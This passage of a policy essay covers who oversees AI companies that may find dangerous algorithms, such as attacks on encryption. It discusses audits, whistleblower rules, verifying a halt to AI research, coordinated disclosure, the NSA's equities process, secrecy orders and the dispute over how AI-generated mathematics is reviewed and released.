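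Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators do not provide control if they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They want companies to record who made each important decision, who objected and whether anyone could still reverse it. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would learn who made each decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. A company could keep details secret for a stated reason and period, but could not hide that the record exists. This system would reveal almost nothing useful to a rival. It would help most with the concern about a few people gaining power, because it would show who had the authority to refuse.

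For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their arrangements. The authority to stop a project would come later, through contracts and then laws. Until then, a company could publish its arrangements and still continue a project that its evaluators thought dangerous.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law, including that they follow their own frameworks. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, limit note-taking and forbid copies. The company may also remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from the report that the state and the public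 receive.

These precautions should prevent most leaks, but they also mean that a company could pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework, and that officials might never see the evidence behind a reassuring conclusion.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a project that the company left out of every report. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Limiting protection to reports made to these recipients keeps trade secrets from competitors, but it leaves employees who go to a newspaper unprotected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

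Few people qualify for California's special whistleblower protection, which covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it, and an ordinary researcher may have to rely on general whistleblower law. Even a covered employee might have no protection for reporting only that the company has a method that is 10 times as efficient, because having one isn't a violation or, by itself, a specific danger. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

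Payment might encourage more people to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying an American programme for financial whistleblowers, which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under California's cap on penalties, a 30% award would be at most $300,000 per violation. A senior researcher with valuable shares might forfeit more than that by losing their job.

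### Checking limits on research itself

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a much more ambitious kind of oversight, which would enforce an agreement between governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Governments would have to limit research as well as chips, because better methods would let developers do more with the hardware they were allowed to keep. They would also have to check that nobody was secretly looking for such methods.

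The search for new algorithms is hard to detect when it takes very little equipment. About half of the methods that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Researchers need large-scale tests to find out which ideas are worth using, and those tests are easier to detect. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of catching the later stages of a project than its first discovery.

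Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and resident inspectors like those who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research, without revealing the company's other secrets. But someone would have to make sure the company showed the AI all its code and had not found a way to fool it.

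Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in capability. If a company declared 10²⁵ operations and its model performed like one trained with 10²⁶, the company might have a hidden method. This test would raise many false alarms. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between the 10th and 90th percentiles, about one ordinary model in 18 is at least 10 times as efficient as the typical one. A surprising result would therefore be a good reason to ask questions, but not proof that anyone had broken the agreement.

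A halt would expose more company secrets than any other remedy. Inspectors might see research plans, training code and records of failed experiments, which together could save a rival years of work. Scher also includes measures to stop algorithms from spreading and to review some research before publication, so a halt would keep more methods secret from the public while giving inspectors a better view of them.

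Scher expects outlawing the research would deter most people, and guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's worth of work would take 10 to 100 years. He calls the figure speculative. It could be far too optimistic if AI systems do most of the research by then, since a secret project could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its hardware allowed.

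## Who should be told of a dangerous algorithm, and when

The companies that made the encryption discoveries behind the NSA's warning had to decide for themselves whom to tell, because little law covered the question. Computer security has an established procedure for disclosing software flaws, but it works badly for a broken encryption algorithm, and there is no agreed replacement.

### From a software flaw to a broken cipher

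People who found software flaws used to argue for one of two policies, which Babbush and Neven call "No Disclosure" and "Full Disclosure". Supporters of no disclosure argued that publishing a flaw gives attackers instructions. Those who favored full disclosure argued that publicity lets users protect themselves and pushes companies to make repairs. Most of the field settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, a version of which is now the international standard ISO/IEC 29147.

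The finder of a software flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90. The maker writes a patch, users install it, and the finder publishes the details. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes anyway, so the maker has a reason to hurry.

Reporting a flaw privately works if one organisation can repair it. But thousands of organisations have built RSA into browsers, bank cards and industrial equipment, and its inventors can't change any of those products. Telling everyone who would have to act amounts to telling the public. Someone who found a way to break RSA could tell only the largest technology companies, which would protect many people quickly but leave smaller firms exposed.

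Occasionally, so few organisations need to act that researchers can warn them privately. In 2008 a team that included Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens exploited weaknesses in MD5, an old method of making digital fingerprints, to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. They warned browser makers privately before announcing the attack that December, and the company whose certificates they had exploited stopped using MD5 within hours of the announcement.

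A deadline of 45 or 90 days is far too short for replacing a cipher or a fingerprint method everywhere. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed that SHA-1, a widely used alternative to MD5, was weaker than its designers had intended. The main browsers kept accepting SHA-1 certificates for about 12 more years, until 2017, when researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

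New encryption also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. Signatures are easier to fix because people can stop accepting the old kind, as long as the devices that check them can be updated.

Most users are supposed to be safe by the time the finder publishes. But in 2012, more than three years after the forged certificate, researchers discovered that spying software called Flame had forged a Microsoft signature by attacking MD5, which Microsoft had left in one of its licensing services. Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so they could probably have forged the signature without the public research.

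### Four ways to break the news

Suppose someone finds a practical attack on a cipher, and the attack runs on ordinary computers. After a warning, operators need 48 months to replace the cipher, whether or not they have the details. Attackers need 24 months to find the method by themselves. A public warning doubles their speed, and full publication lets them attack within three months. If the person who found the attack never tells anyone, somebody notices the first attacks a year after they begin.

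| Arrangement | Who learns first | What everyone else learns | Attackers ready (month) | Replacement finished (month) | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Everyone | Everything at once | 3 | 48 | 45 |
| Private review for two months | Chosen experts | A warning after the review, details after replacement | 13 | 50 | 37 |
| Government first, for a year | Officials | A warning after a year, details after replacement | 18 | 60 | 42 |
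| Indefinite secrecy | Only the holder | Nothing until someone notices an attack | 24 | 84 | 60 |

Private review does best here, but only if the details stay secret after the warning. Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. If attackers worked out the details that quickly, they would be ready in month 4 and operators would be exposed for 46 months, slightly longer than if the finder had published immediately.

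Telling the government first helps the government most. Its systems would finish in month 48 and be exposed for 30 months, compared with 42 months for everyone else's.

The last column matters for signatures, because an attacker can forge them only after finding the method. For recorded messages that must stay secret for decades, the date when replacement finishes matters more. By that measure, immediate publication and a short review are almost equally good, and a year's delay is clearly worse. Anyone who has a practical attack on encryption should therefore warn others quickly, even if they withhold the method.

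The example leaves out attacks that turn out to be useless, like the one on lattices in November, for which a two-month review does almost no harm. It also assumes that operators will act on a warning that gives no details, but the slow retirement of SHA-1 suggests that many wait for a demonstration.

### The agency that warns and the agency that listens

A government can order its own departments to replace a cipher and can warn banks and telephone companies with more authority than a software firm can. But in the United States, the agency that knows most about encryption is the NSA, which both protects sensitive government systems and intercepts foreign communications. A secret attack on a popular cipher makes it harder for the agency to protect those systems but easier to read the communications it intercepts.

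The government's procedure for such conflicts is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it, and other agencies have five working days to say whether it affects their interests. Those agencies then discuss whether to disclose the flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. If they can't agree, a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies votes. The government tries to tell the maker within seven working days of a decision to disclose, and every year it reconsiders each flaw it has kept.

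The departments of Commerce and Homeland Security sit on the board and have reason to speak for defenders. But the NSA runs the secretariat. An agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function must also report it to the NSA, which submits it to the process. The other board members would struggle to check the NSA's account of how much intelligence a flaw provides.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the security flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. For 2023, the US government reported disclosing 39 flaws without saying how many it had kept. The NSA kept an earlier flaw, in Windows, too long. It reportedly exploited the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for doing so. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but that May the WannaCry attack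 used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked elliptic-curve certificates, even though the flaw would have been valuable to spies. The agency's December 2026 warning is further evidence that it sometimes puts defence ahead of spying.

When an encryption algorithm is broken, the agency can steer its own side towards safer encryption without explaining why, and keep reading the traffic of anyone who doesn't follow. It can rarely do this with a software flaw. The NSA did something similar in the 1970s, when it helped protect DES against differential cryptanalysis and kept the attack secret. Operators who heard the agency's December warning can at least take the same precautions as the government, but they can't tell whether the government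 is also exploiting the discoveries.

A company that finds an attack can reduce the conflict by telling several bodies with different duties, such as NIST and an allied country's cyber agency, on the same day, and by setting a date in advance for a public warning. It should be careful about signing agreements with the government, because the charter lets agreements with private partners restrict what the government can disclose.

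### Voluntary review in the 1980s

The NSA has tried to see cryptography papers before publication. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that presenting such work at an international conference might break arms-export law. The researchers presented it anyway. The next year George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on a cipher device, and the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret. It withdrew the order after protests.

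The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a gentler arrangement. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publishing, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Some authors did send their papers, but the arrangement could not stop a determined author, or a colleague with a copy, from publishing. In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained the paper, posted it on the internet.

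Voluntary review might work better for discoveries that only a few companies' internal models can make, because the government would need a few executives to agree instead of thousands of academics. It would stop working once a public model could make the same discovery. Scher lists compulsory review among the measures for enforcing a halt to AI research, though it would cover only research that the halt agreement allowed under supervision.

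### Secrecy orders and what they cost

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the US Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and face a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply may claim compensation. In recent years about 6,000 orders have been in force.

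The government has not always used this power sensibly. In 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on three Israeli researchers, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, who had applied for a patent on a way to prove one's identity with zero-knowledge proofs. They had already described the method at conferences in several countries. The office withdrew the order within weeks.

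The Act covers only people who apply for a patent. AI companies mostly protect their training methods by keeping them secret, and a company with a way to break encryption would have little reason to file. When an AI method goes unpublished, a secrecy order is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

The best evidence of the harm such orders do comes from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the government had ordered inventors to keep secret, in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could follow the inventions and their owners afterwards and compare them with inventions and technical fields that the orders had affected less.

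He found that firms moved their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders, and that this lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. The orders also made it harder for firms to turn the inventions into products and for other inventors to build on them. But they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

Officials chose the inventions they thought most important, and wartime fields might have developed unusually afterwards even without the orders, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. Gross also measured how secrecy harmed inventors but not how it harmed the enemy, so his results can't show whether the orders were worthwhile. They do suggest that a temporary order can keep doing harm long after it ends. An AI company that expected the government to suppress its work on encryption might move its researchers, including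 those who would have tested replacement encryption, to other subjects.

### What American courts would allow

The US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to stop someone from publishing. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban in advance. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

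Judges have occasionally allowed a ban on publication. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. He could rely on a law that specifically restricts information about nuclear weapons, but no equivalent law covers mathematics. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

If publishing a method would let anyone forge bank transfers the next day, the government would have a much stronger case for blocking publication than it had against Bernstein. It would still have to explain how silencing one publisher would help if a rival company had the same method.

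These limits apply to the government but not to employers. A company can forbid its staff from publishing what they find at work, and courts enforce the secrecy agreements of people with security clearances. A researcher at an AI company in 2026 may therefore have less practical freedom to publish an attack than a professor had in 1978.

### The dispute over chosen reviewers

With so few legal controls, companies choose who sees a result early, and mathematicians have objected to how they choose. In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent panel of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members are unpaid and can only advise. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* wrongly describes the panel as OpenAI's creation. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*,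 Hairer (2026), a member, wrote that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say publicly apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, after a survey of mathematicians received more than 600 replies. It asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Under its recommendations, companies that do so anyway should release significant results as soon as possible, in repositories that no AI company controls, and publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost.

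On 25 October the panel advised companies not to choose in advance which mathematicians would receive results and present them to the community. It gave three reasons, according to smartmania.cz's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. A chosen expert can start on the next paper before competitors know there is anything to build on. Famous names can make an unchecked claim look approved. A company may also pick people who are well known or friendly towards it and overlook those most likely to find a mistake.

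OpenAI announced three results the next day. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand them. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, the experts recommended a different approach for each subject. OpenAI released the mathematics directly, released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a group to explain it, and let a group of physicists decide whether to publish the third result.

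OpenAI's terms address some of the panel's objections but do not change who sees a result first. The experts may share the material and publish their own conclusions. OpenAI also gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and conferences on AI-generated results. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company claims no academic credit and has asked for ideas on "how to broaden participation".

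The three computer scientists reviewing the refutation tried to make up for this. In *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they explained their position and invited colleagues to take part. They also asked who should receive AI results early, how to reward the people who check and explain them, and how to support students, smartmania.cz reports. One of the three, Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard that releasing a proof "does not provide equal access to the tools that produced it". Access to those tools would remain unequal even if proofs were released through the panel's preferred repositories.

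The physics result best supports the panel. OpenAI says its model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, five physicists are holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. They have good reason to protect their reputations, but nobody outside the group can help them find errors. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, and within a month a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the machine-checked version did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the machine-checked version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

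Some mathematicians object to open release too. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and complained that OpenAI had ignored the panel's request to stop such testing. A company can therefore expect criticism whether it withholds results or releases more than people can read.

The panel was advising on mathematics in general, and its rule suits results that can't hurt anyone. If Anthropic had applied that rule to the lattice attack, it would have published before anybody knew whether the attack worked on real keys. But two of the panel's reasons for the rule matter more when a result is dangerous. Early access is worth money if a result can move the price of Bitcoin, and the people Anthropic briefed in November included a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. A company that picks its own reviewers may also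 prefer people who will call its result harmless. For a possible attack on encryption, a short private review still seems better than immediate publication, but an outside body should choose the reviewers and forbid them to trade on what they learn.

Somebody would also have to decide which results need such a review. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis seemed unrelated to encryption, but researchers soon used it to attack structured lattices, as CIRG notes. Although that attack was not practical, a future one might be.

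### Failed attacks as evidence

CIRG asks AI companies to report their failed attacks and the effort behind them. In mathematics, AGMAI similarly wants any company that releases many results at once to say how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve, and how it chose the problems. Such reports would help mathematicians judge how capable a model is and cryptographers decide which systems to trust.

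Suppose a standards body is choosing between two encryption schemes, A and B, and thinks each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that today's best models could find. A company spends a month attacking A, which would reveal such a flaw 80% of the time, and a weekend attacking B, which would reveal one 10% of the time. Both attacks fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A has such a flaw is now

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

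and for B it is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9%

If the company reports only that it found no attack on either scheme, they look equally safe.

Computing time alone is a poor measure of effort, because a weak model can miss a flaw even after searching for a month. A company could also plant known flaws in copies of a scheme and report how often the model finds them. Outsiders could then base the 80% in the example on that rate, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

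Companies have reasons to resist disclosing figures on effort, since competitors would learn how much computing power a company had used and how capable its unreleased models were. A list of failed approaches could save attackers from repeating them. This risk seems small compared with the benefit to people choosing new standards, who can't easily reverse their choice later.

Regular reports could reveal a break by omission. If a company reported every three months on ten schemes and then left one out, readers would suspect that it had broken the missing one. A company that had broken a scheme would therefore have to reveal the break early, give a false report or stop reporting. It could reduce this risk by publishing each report a year late, which would leave time to issue a warning first, or by reporting through a group that combined results from several companies.

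In November, Anthropic partly met CIRG's request by saying which kinds of lattice attack it had failed to improve. If OpenAI's researchers are avoiding such work, as they have reportedly been told to, they will have no failed attacks to report, and cryptographers will have less evidence about which systems can withstand OpenAI's models.
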